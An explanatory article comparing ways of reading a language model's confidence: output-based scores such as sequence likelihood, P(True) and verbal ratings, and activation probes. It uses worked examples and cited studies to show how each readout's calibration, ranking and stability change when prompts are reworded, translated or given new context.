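# Are internal probe readouts more stable than output confidence in language models?

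## What are the different ways to read a model's confidence?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. It is not designed to directly provide a number for how confident it is that a claim is true or that its own answer is right, so researchers have built several procedures to obtain one. These procedures, called readouts, turn a model's outputs or internal activity into a number between 0 and 1 for a claim or an answer. Readouts that use the model's outputs are together called output confidence. Others use a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activity while leaving the model unchanged. Knowing how to compute these numbers doesn't settle whether any of them should count as a credence, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

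Many papers use one readout and call it "confidence" without distinguishing it from the others. Tran (2026) argues in *Not One Belief* that papers which calibrate different measures under that name do not report comparable numbers. Some evidence for this comes from Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. Across five Qwen2.5 models, they found that the confidence models stated in words had a correlation of only about 0.09 with signals from the models' activations and from their repeated answers.

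### One claim on its way through a model

When a language model reads the claim "Paris is in France", it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers called hidden activations, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position with information from that position and the ones before it, so the vector at "France" can carry information about the whole claim. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations each, in experiments on telling true statements from false ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token that could come next. After "Paris is in", it might give "France" a probability of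 0.4 and spread the rest over "the", "Europe" and thousands of other tokens.

### Readouts from the output

Sequence likelihood combines these token probabilities into one score for the whole sentence. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.001 as the first word, then gives "is" 0.1, "in" 0.05 and "France" 0.4. The probability of the sentence is their product, 0.000002. Each additional token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long sentences have low probabilities whatever they assert. To adjust for length, researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities and exponentiate the result, which gives about 0.038 here. If the same fact is worded as "Paris is a French city", the token probabilities might be 0.001, 0.1, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.1, which makes the sentence a hundred times less probable and lowers the averaged score to 0.029.

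*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's answer to a question by averaging the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, leaving out those of the prompt. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) averages over the question's tokens instead, to get a score before the model answers. The rationale is that a model will probably get a question wrong if it assigns low probability to the question's text. The literature calls both scores sequence probability or likelihood, though they measure different things.

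To measure P(True), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability of "(A)". If the model puts 0.72 on A and 0.18 on B, dividing 0.72 by their sum gives 0.8. Because the claim is already in the prompt, the score reflects the probability of the label "(A)" rather than the probability of the claim's wording. With no worked examples in the prompt, Kadavath and colleagues found P(True) poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 when the models judged their own answers. Worked examples improved the calibration, and on short-answer tasks it also helped to show the model several of its own attempts at the question.

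Verbal confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Typically the model answers first, then a second prompt shows it the answer and asks for a rating. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for probabilities up to 0.1 to "Almost certain" for those above 0.9. Xia and colleagues tried seven wordings, which ask for a probability, confidence or certainty on various scales, or for a phrase that a fixed table converts into a number ("About Even" becomes 0.5). Verbal confidence is popular largely because it needs no access to the model's internals or even to its token probabilities. Its weakness is that ratings tend to bunch at the top of the scale. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher.

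In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence merely restates its token probabilities, working mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. When they copied the activations at the line break after an answer from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. These activations also explained substantial variation in stated confidence that token log-probabilities did not. Verbal confidence is thus an output that draws on an internal signal formed before the model reaches the rating. "Internal" and "output" describe where a researcher takes the measurement, and the information behind the two can overlap.

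Another method is to sample ten answers to the same question and measure how often they agree. This works for questions, but Mahaut and colleagues note that it cannot score a statement supplied to the model.

### Readouts from the activations

To build a probe, a researcher collects statements with known labels, runs each through the model, and records the activations at one chosen layer and token. Call that list of numbers h. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

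probability = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The weights w define a direction in activation space. If the labels are "true" and "false", this is the truth direction, and a statement scores higher the further its activations lie along it.

Logistic regression, the standard way to find w and b, chooses the values that make the training labels most probable. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that if the direction of some other feature of the text is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference. The resulting probe separates the training statements well but no longer points along the truth direction. They instead subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true statements and use the difference as w. In their experiments on Meta's LLaMA-2 models, this mean-difference direction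 classified about as well as logistic regression, and pushing activations along it had more effect on the models' outputs.

Suppose there are only two activations instead of 4,096, and they average (2, 1) for the true training statements and (0, 0) for the false ones. Subtracting the false average from the true one gives w = (2, 1). Placing the boundary halfway between the averages, at (1, 0.5), requires b = −2.5. If "Paris is in France" produces the activations (1.8, 0.9), the weighted sum is 2 × 1.8 + 1 × 0.9 = 4.5. Adding b leaves 2, so the probe's output is σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

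Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network instead of the single weighted sum. Their method, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), passes the activations through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and ends in the same σ. It can learn curved boundaries, so it has no single truth direction. They used 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, each time training on all topics but one and testing on the one left out. At the best layer, accuracy on the unseen topic averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing.

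Both kinds of probe need labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which works without them. CCS relies on the fact that a claim and its negation cannot both be true.

1. Write each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations for both versions.
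2. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word ends the text.
3. Look for weights w and a constant b that give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with as small a loss as possible, where the loss is [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss penalizes a pair of probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalizes probabilities close to 0.5. If "Is Paris in France?" yields 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the readout for the claim is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.85. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything has a loss of 0 on the first term but 0.25 on the second. The loss is lower for a pair of 0.99 and 0.01 than for 0.6 and 0.4, so CCS favors extreme scores even for claims that warrant moderate ones.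 The loss also stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so it cannot determine which end of the scale means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

### True statements and correct answers

Probes also differ in what their labels mean. A truth probe separates true statements from false ones, whoever wrote them. A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer to a question is right. Kadavath and colleagues describe the first as a question about the world and the second as a question about the model. One readout can be low while the other is high without contradiction. A good truth readout should be near 0 for "Paris is in Poland", while a good correctness readout should be near 1 for "Which country is Paris in?", because almost any model will answer correctly.

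Marks and Tegmark built truth probes, explicitly limiting "truth" to the factuality of simple statements, which they distinguish from correct question answering. Tran's probe predicts whether an answer is correct, using logistic regression on the last layer's activations, averaged over the answer's tokens. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree with one another. Mahaut and colleagues use the label P(True) for any estimate that a stated claim is true, including a probe's, but here it means only the probability on the token for "true".

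One kind of correctness readout uses only the question. Kadavath and colleagues called it P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and added the question to the training data once per answer, so a question with 20 right answers appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They retrained the whole model along with the new classifier, while later studies such as that of Xia and colleagues fit only a probe to the activations at the question's last token. P(IK) doesn't depend on the answer, so the score is the same whether the model then answers "France" or "Poland".

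Correctness readouts, unlike truth probes, may measure only how hard a question is in general, rather than anything particular to the model. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for P(IK). *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) partly supports the concern. Early in a model's reasoning, the activations added little to a simple estimate of question difficulty when the comparison ran across many questions, but they could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. The timing of the readout also matters. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes on activations from after the solution had lower calibration error than probes on activations from before it, through most of the network.

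### Ranking and calibration

A readout can rank true claims above false ones, and its scores can match how often the claims are true. These two qualities are largely independent. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a readout scores a random true claim above a random false one. Suppose a readout gives three true claims scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two false claims scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The true claim scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

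A readout is well calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are true. Dividing all five scores above by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but the average score drops to 0.064 even though 60% of the claims are true. Giving every claim a score of 0.6 instead makes the calibration perfect but lowers the AUROC to 0.5. Researchers usually report calibration as expected calibration error (ECE), which they calculate by sorting the scores into bins and averaging the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of true claims. The Brier score, the average squared distance between score and outcome, reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. Lower is better, and it is 0.15 for the original five scores and 0.24 for the constant 0.6.

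In practice, a readout can come close to giving the same confidence for every question. On 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly, Ghosh and colleagues found a lower ECE for verbal confidence (0.037, after calibration) than for agreement among sampled answers (0.070). Verbal confidence had the lower ECE because it stayed near the average success rate. Agreement was twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones and had the best Brier score, at 0.147, compared with 0.152 for the probe and 0.171 for verbal confidence.

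Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. Platt scaling replaces σ(z), where z is the raw score, with σ(az + c), where a and c are fitted on a separate set of labeled examples. In the two-dimensional example, "Paris is in France" had z = 2 and σ(z) = 0.88. If the probe is overconfident, the fit might give a = 0.5 and c = −0.2, and the calibrated probability is σ(0.8) = 0.69. As long as a is positive, the order of the claims does not change, so the AUROC does not change either. In Xia and colleagues' averages for the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Platt scaling cut the ECE of sequence likelihood from 0.28 to 0.10 and left its AUROC at 0.70.

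Probes also need calibration, even though their output already looks like a probability. When Azaria and Mitchell applied SAPLMA to sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, the classifier labeled about 70% of them true, though only about half were. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88 lifted accuracy at the 28th layer from 64% to 71%. Calibration can also affect how readouts compare. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a neural-network probe had the lowest ECE of six signals before Platt scaling, but the output-based signals were much more competitive afterward.

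### Why activations might be steadier

The case for expecting steadier numbers from a probe goes back to Azaria and Mitchell, and it has two halves. One concerns what a model must represent in order to predict text. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a likely continuation is that people once believed this; after "The Earth orbits the sun", a likely one moves on to other planets. A model that predicts both well needs some internal trace of whether the preceding sentence was true. The other half concerns the output. The probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are, and neither has much to do with truth. Azaria and Mitchell set the two numbers side by side for a handful of statements in OPT-6.7b:

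| Statement | True? | Sentence probability | SAPLMA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat | No | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 |
| The world is round and rotates | Yes | 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.62 |
| Harry Potter is fictional | Yes | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.93 |
| Harry Potter is an imaginary figure | Yes | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.84 |
| Kevin Durant is a basketball player | Yes | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.99 |
| Kevin Duarnt is a basketball player | Yes | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.71 |
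| Kevin Durant is a basketeer | Yes | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.05 |

Misspelling a name makes the sentence almost 200 billion times less probable, while the probe's score falls only from 0.99 to 0.71. But the probe's score can also depend on wording, since one rare word reversed its classification in the last row. Marks and Tegmark show more systematically how the output depends on phrasing. In LLaMA-2-70B, the log-probability of plain statements about which country a city is in had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth. With "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" remains the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Mahaut and colleagues conjecture that estimates from hidden states should be "less subject to surface-level features", meaning how a claim is phrased.

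This argument is strongest against sequence likelihood. P(True) and verbal confidence do not shrink because a claim is long or its words are rare, so a case against them has to rest on experiments. When Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b a few examples and then asked whether a claim was true, its accuracy was about 54%. Comparing "It is true that X" with "It is false that X", which cancels the effects of length and word frequency, reached 56%. But OPT-6.7b was poor at following any such instruction, and without examples it never exceeded 52%. Mahaut and colleagues later found that models with instruction training always did better on such prompts than their counterparts without it, so part of the probe's early lead is probably due to the model Azaria and Mitchell had to use.

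Burns and colleagues reported the first direct figures on stability. Across an average of nine prompts per dataset, the accuracy of CCS had a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the models' calibrated answers and 6.9 for their uncalibrated ones. Two features of the experiment limit what these figures show. They trained CCS on all the prompts and normalized the activations separately for each, which removes some of the effect of wording before the activations reach the probe. They also measured accuracy over whole test sets, and two prompts can produce the same accuracy but different judgments about which claims are true.

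The conjecture requires a probe's score to stay steady when a statement is reworded. Rewording always changes the activations, so the score will be steady only if they move mainly at right angles to the truth direction, w. Training on statements that all follow one template does nothing to ensure this. In the two-dimensional probe, if rewording "Paris is in France" shifts its activations from (1.8, 0.9) to (1.5, 1.5), the weighted sum is still 4.5 and the score is still 0.88, because the shift is at right angles to w. A shift to (1.4, 0.7) is smaller, but it runs along w and lowers the score to 0.73.

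## What does it mean for a confidence readout to be stable?

A readout is stable if its score changes little when something irrelevant to the claim's truth changes. In the two-dimensional example, rewording a statement lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.73, which is one kind of instability. Researchers also vary instructions, languages and the text that comes before a question. Some measure changes in each claim's score, while others measure changes in how the claims rank or in an average over a whole test set. Two research teams can therefore both call a readout "robust" after measuring different things.

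### What can change

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question or statement | "Paris is in France" becomes "Paris is a French city" | The claim |
| Answering instruction | "Answer the question" becomes "Provide an answer to the question" | The question |
| Confidence request | A rating from 0 to 100 becomes a rating from 0 to 20 | The question and the answer |
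| Language | An English question becomes a Hindi one | The fact in question |
| Surrounding context | A compliment or an earlier exchange comes before the question | The question |

These changes can have very different effects on the same readout. The standard deviation of a model's stated confidence averaged 0.014 when Xia and colleagues reworded the answering instruction, and 0.087 when they changed the confidence request. They suggest that a reworded answering instruction usually leads to the same answer, so the later request for a rating is almost identical each time. Changing the confidence request can't affect a probe that reads the end of the answer, so the probe is necessarily more stable than verbal confidence under that kind of change, because the model computes those activations only from earlier text.

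Changing the scale can alter a confidence score even if the model writes the same number. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence on various scales. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the ratings stayed clustered near the top. A rating of 90 converts to 0.90 on the first scale but (90 − 60)/40 = 0.75 on the second.

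In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) varied the language of the question, the answer and the instruction asking whether the answer was true. Translating only the instruction, with every answer held fixed, changed the calibration error of P(True) by up to 0.04.

Sequence likelihood depends heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, scored the same answers after a bare question and after the longer prompt that originally produced them. Across five models and four datasets, the mean score rose from 0.149 to 0.732 with the longer prompt, and the AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. They call this a change of context, although the instruction in the prompt caused most of the change in how the score compared with stated confidence.

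Some context gives the model no reason to change its confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) places criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks before a task, none of which is evidence for or against a factual claim. Other context is evidence, and a readout may be right to change in response. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) therefore tests for both stability when a rewording carries the same information and responsiveness when the evidence changes.

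### What can stay fixed

A readout can keep the same AUROC while its scores for individual claims change a lot. Suppose it gives two true claims scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two false claims scores of 0.7 and 0.2. After a rewording, the true claims score 0.6 and 0.9, and the false ones 0.2 and 0.7. Every score has moved by at least 0.3, but the AUROC is 0.75 both times. A rewording can also shift the scores without changing their ranking. If it halves all four original scores, a system that accepts claims scoring above 0.5 now rejects all of them.

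Mahaut and colleagues found that a probe's overall performance can stay stable while its scores for individual facts change. They wrote about eight paraphrases of each statement and scored them with the same probe, without retraining it. The area under the precision-recall curve, which like AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, stayed roughly the same across sets of paraphrases. For many facts the probe's score barely changed, but for others its standard deviation across paraphrases reached 0.5. Translation into French and Polish gave a similar result. In models with at least 40 billion parameters, the rank correlation between scores in any two languages was above 0.7, but the scores still differed significantly between languages.

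Output confidence shows the same gap. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares ratings that two models, DeepSeek and Sonnet, gave the same fixed answers under equivalent prompts. Changing only the prompt moved the ratings of 4.0% to 9.1% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. A paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while the two prompt variants lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. Accuracy can also stay stable when the answers themselves don't. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing sometimes changed many of a model's answers to factual questions but left its overall accuracy almost unchanged.

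The kind of stability that matters depends on the use. A search system that only sorts answers needs a stable ranking, while one that withholds answers below a cut-off needs stable scores. A readout meant to measure a credence also needs a stable score for each claim, because a credence is about a single proposition.

### Measuring stability and sensitivity

Xia and colleagues propose three measures that work on single questions and need no labels for which answers are right. For the first, robustness, they put each question to a model with ten different answering instructions. They keep the instructions that lead to an answer with the same meaning as the default one, and take the standard deviation (SD) of the readout's scores for those answers. Averaged over N questions,

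robustness = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ SD(scores for question i across the retained instructions).

For the other two measures they keep the instruction fixed, sample ten answers to each question, and have GPT-4o sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Call the largest group L and the smallest S. Stability uses the scores within the largest group:

stability = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ SD(scores of the answers in Lᵢ).

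Sensitivity compares differences between the groups with differences inside the largest one. Let Δ(G, H) be the average absolute difference between a score from group G and a score from group H, over all pairs. Then

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δ(Lᵢ, Sᵢ) − Δ(Lᵢ, Lᵢ)|.

Suppose a model answers "Which country is Paris in?" four times. Three answers are versions of "France", with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one is "Poland", with a score of 0.3. The standard deviation of the three "France" scores is 0.08, so stability is 1 minus 0.08, or 0.92. The "France" scores are on average 0.50 away from the "Poland" score and 0.09 away from one another, counting each score's zero distance from itself. Sensitivity is the difference between these two averages, 0.41.

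High values of robustness and stability mean less than they seem to, because the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so neither measure can fall below 0.5. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters named the element with the symbol Ti. It stated a confidence of 1 in the same answer under five instructions and 0 under the other five, which gave a robustness of 0.50. Robustness also leaves out instructions that changed the answer. Xia and colleagues retained an average of 88% of the instructions on the dataset TriviaQA but only 64% on PopQA, so the measure misses many cases in which the model's answer was unstable.

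Sensitivity has a different limitation, because it doesn't show the direction of a change. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for "France" and 0.7 for "Poland" would also give 0.41. Xia and colleagues therefore checked whether sensitivity was higher when one group of answers was right and the other wrong. Sensitivity rose from 0.23 to 0.35 for P(True) and from 0.17 to 0.27 for SAPLMA, but hardly changed for verbal confidence.

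### The constant-estimator problem

A readout can be perfectly stable because it takes no account of the answer. Xia and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation of 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. They drew a difficulty d for every question, uniformly between 0 and 1, and made each answer right with probability 1 − d. They treated all right answers to a question as having one meaning and all wrong answers as having another. Then they compared four artificial readouts:

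| Readout | Score for an answer | ECE | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 1 − d for every answer to the question | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 1 with probability 1 − d, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Prior | 0.5 for everything | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The constant readout would look good in most evaluations. Its calibration is almost perfect because each score equals the chance that an answer to that question is right. Its AUROC is high because right answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong answers from hard ones. If p = 1 − d is a question's score, the scores have density 2p for right answers and 2(1 − p) for wrong ones. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, is then ∫₀¹ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 5/6, or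 0.83. Yet the readout can't help choose between "France" and "Poland" because it gives them the same score.

The random readout has the opposite fault. Its low stability shows that its sensitivity is above zero only because its scores are noisy. Stability and sensitivity are therefore evidence of a good readout only when they occur together.

Real readouts can come close to the constant one. P(IK) sees only the question, and its sensitivity was 0.00 on all four datasets that Xia and colleagues used. Ordinary AUROC does not expose the problem, as *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows by splitting it into two parts:

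AUROC = λ · AUROC(within questions) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between questions),

where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. Any readout that uses only the question scores exactly 0.5 on the within-question part, because every pair is a tie. With one answer per question, λ is 0 and the within-question part disappears altogether.

Even when researchers sample several answers per question, λ is usually tiny. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99% of right-wrong pairs on average came from different questions, and a certainty score based on token logits had an AUROC of 0.799 overall but only 0.583 among answers to the same question. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a larger gap for a predictor based only on task difficulty, which had an AUROC of 0.945 overall and 0.5 within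 tasks.

Correctness probes partly have this problem. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tests a probe on questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly across ten samples. The probe's within-question AUROC was 0.65 for one model and 0.64 for the other, clearly above guessing but below its overall AUROC on every dataset. Stated confidence did worse, at 0.60 and 0.54. Much of the probe's apparent skill came from separating easy questions from hard ones. Rewording a question rarely changes how hard it is, so a probe could be stable under paraphrase for that reason alone.

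A truth probe needs a similar check on statements. If it gives 0.9 to every paraphrase of "Paris is in France" and every paraphrase of "Paris is in Poland", it is perfectly stable but gives no information about where Paris is.

### Compressed scales

A readout can also look stable because its scores are squeezed into a narrow part of the scale. Suppose readout A gives 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 for three paraphrases of a claim, and readout B gives 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65. The standard deviation is 0.008 for A and 0.122 for B, which is 15 times as large. But probabilities near 1 have little room to move. The log-odds of a probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), stretch out both ends of the scale:

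| Readout | Probabilities | Log-odds | Range in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 3.48, 3.89, 4.60 | 1.12 |
| B | 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 | −0.62, 0.00, 0.62 | 1.24 |

On this scale, the two readouts are about equally unstable. A's odds that the claim is true roughly triple between its lowest and highest scores, from 32:1 to 99:1. B's odds grow by a factor of about 3.4, from 0.54:1 to 1.86:1.

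Log-odds are the natural scale for a linear probe because they recover the weighted sum w·h + b from the output of σ. A change in log-odds is proportional to how far the activations moved along the probe's direction. Log-odds are also the natural scale for P(True), which Yeom and colleagues compute by applying σ to the difference between the model's raw scores for "True" and "False". The probability scale still matters for decisions, since only B crosses 0.5.

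Verbal confidence fits this scale badly. In Dai and Wang's experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of exactly 100 in 68% of cases, and a probability of 1 has infinite log-odds. Researchers can cap such ratings at 0.99, for example, but the choice of cap affects the result. Rounding also hides small changes. If a model writes 95 for a wide range of internal states, its confidence will look stable as its internal state changes, until the rating drops to 90.

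Calibration can compress a readout's scale without improving the readout. In Xia and colleagues' averages for the science dataset SciQ, Platt scaling raised the robustness of sequence likelihood from 0.94 to 0.99, but lowered its sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04 and left its AUROC at 0.68. The scores moved closer together both for answers that meant the same thing and for answers that didn't. Converting to log-odds does not fully solve this problem, because Platt scaling with a = 0.5 halves every difference in log-odds.

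A better correction is to compare the variation within each claim with the variation between claims. Suppose a readout gives one claim 0.8 and 0.6 under two wordings, and another claim 0.4 and 0.2. The variance between the claims' averages is 0.04 and the variance within claims is 0.01, so differences between claims account for 80% of the total variance. Dividing every score by ten also divides the standard deviations by ten, but leaves this share at 80%. If the scores are in log-odds, Platt scaling doesn't change the share either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to models that grade other models' answers, and attributes 55% of the variance in repeated scores to differences between questions and 45% to noise. A high share does not prove that a readout tracks truth, since the constant readout would reach 100%.

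### What a fair comparison needs

To compare a probe with output confidence, researchers need to test both on the same claims or answers, with the same changes in wording. Kim and Kang keep each answer and its correctness label fixed while they change how they score it. If the answer isn't fixed, a reworded prompt may produce a different one, and the score could be right to change. They also recommend computing a confidence interval for the difference between two readouts on the same items, rather than comparing two averages.

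The probe must be frozen, meaning that researchers train it once and then apply it unchanged. Retraining it for every wording would show only that some probe can separate true from false under each wording, not that one readout gives the same number under all of them. Tran trains a probe on a model's first answers in a conversation and computes every later score with the same weights. The mean and variance used to standardize the activations also stay fixed at their training values, unlike in the CCS experiments of Burns and colleagues. *Shared Doubt* (2026) also uses a frozen probe, trained in one language and applied to others. The test questions should also be new to the probe, because Tran's main finding about the probe did not hold in four models when he tested it on questions outside the training set.

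Each readout's scale also needs to stay fixed across wordings. Researchers can fit Platt scaling for each readout on one set of labeled examples in the original wording, then use that fit for every other wording. Refitting it for each wording would hide the kind of instability that the comparison is supposed to measure. Kim and Kang found that a calibration fitted in one context did not carry over to another.

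The comparison should include both stability and sensitivity for the same items. Suppose one readout moves by 0.02 when "Paris is in France" is reworded and by 0.03 when "France" is replaced with "Poland". Most of its response to the false claim could be due to wording. A second readout that moves by 0.10 for the rewording and 0.80 for the replacement is less stable, but it separates the true claim from the false one far more clearly.

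## Which readout moves least when the prompt is reworded?

In the largest direct comparison of readouts, verbal confidence was among the steadiest and a probe on the model's finished answer was the least steady, the opposite of what Azaria and Mitchell's argument would suggest. But that comparison reworded only the instruction to answer, and the ranking depends heavily on which part of the prompt changes. Verbal confidence is much less steady when the request for a rating changes, and a probe's score can change a lot when researchers paraphrase the claim.

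### Paraphrased facts

In 2024, Mahaut and colleagues compared probes with output confidence in eight open models of 7 to 47 billion parameters: two sizes of Falcon, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, each with and without instruction training. They took true statements from T-REx, a set of facts from Wikipedia, and made a false version of each by swapping one element, such as changing "France" to "China" in "Victor Hugo was born in France". Their probe was a small neural network on the 24th layer, trained on about 54,000 of these statements. They compared it with the average log-probability of the statement's tokens, a confidence rating from 1 to 10, and the log-probability of "Yes" after a question about whether the statement is true, which is similar to P(True).

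The probe was best at ranking true statements above false ones. On average, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.3 higher than that of sequence likelihood. The other readouts scored at least 0.1 below the probe, except for the ratings given by the instruction-trained Mistral 7B, which came close. The comparison favored the probe, as Mahaut and colleagues acknowledge, because only the probe was trained on labeled examples.

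To test the effect of paraphrasing, they had Mixtral write ten versions of each statement and kept a version only if another model judged that it and the original implied each other. For example, "Michie Mee is an actress by profession" became "Acting is the profession of Michie Mee". They then built ten test sets, each with one randomly chosen paraphrase of every statement. The accuracy of every readout varied by 5 to 10 percentage points at most.

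This test was easy to pass because increases in some scores largely cancel decreases in others. The probe passed even though the standard deviation of its score across paraphrases of the same fact reached 0.5. Scores were least stable for the instruction-trained Falcon 7B and most stable for Mistral 7B. Mahaut and colleagues reported this variation only for the probe, so we can't tell from their figures whether output confidence was any steadier for individual facts.

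They also trained probes to predict from a question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. The accuracy of these question-only probes varied most across the paraphrase sets, although the standard deviation was still only about 3 percentage points, in Mistral 7B. That model answered only about 400 of the 2,800 test questions correctly (14%), so some variation is likely from chance alone. Most other readouts performed close to chance on this task, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The larger variation is weak evidence that question-only probes are unusually sensitive to rewording.

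In a harder test, which used translated statements, the probes trained only on English scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on French and between 0.61 and 0.91 on Polish, where guessing would give 0.5. The ratings and the "Yes" probabilities did no better than chance on translated statements in some Mistral models. The probe's scores for individual facts carried over well to the translations in the large models but poorly in some small ones. In Falcon 40B, English scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with French scores and 0.86 with Polish ones. In the instruction-trained Falcon 7B, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.35. Falcon's developers describe its Polish as limited, so some of this instability may come from the model understanding the sentence poorly rather than from the probe.

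### Reworded instructions

Xia and colleagues tested ten readouts on eleven models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, using 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets. They paired each question, always worded the same way, with ten different instructions, such as "Answer the question as short as possible" and "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question". The models always output the most probable next token, so random sampling could not affect the answers.

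The paper's version of SAPLMA is a probe that predicts whether an answer is correct from the last layer at the answer's last token. It was trained on 2,000 questions from each dataset. P(IK) reads the last token of the question instead. OpenAI does not give outsiders access to GPT-4o's activations, so the probe results cover the other ten models. The table shows averages for SciQ, a set of science questions, and PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure people, places and works. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation across instructions, and sensitivity measures how much the score depends on the meaning of the answer.

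| Readout | SciQ robustness | SciQ sensitivity | PopQA robustness | PopQA sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA probe | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| P(IK) probe | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

SAPLMA also had the lowest robustness on the other two datasets, with 0.87 on Natural Questions and 0.86 on TriviaQA. When the instruction changed, its score had an average standard deviation of about 0.12 across all four datasets, roughly twice that of P(True).

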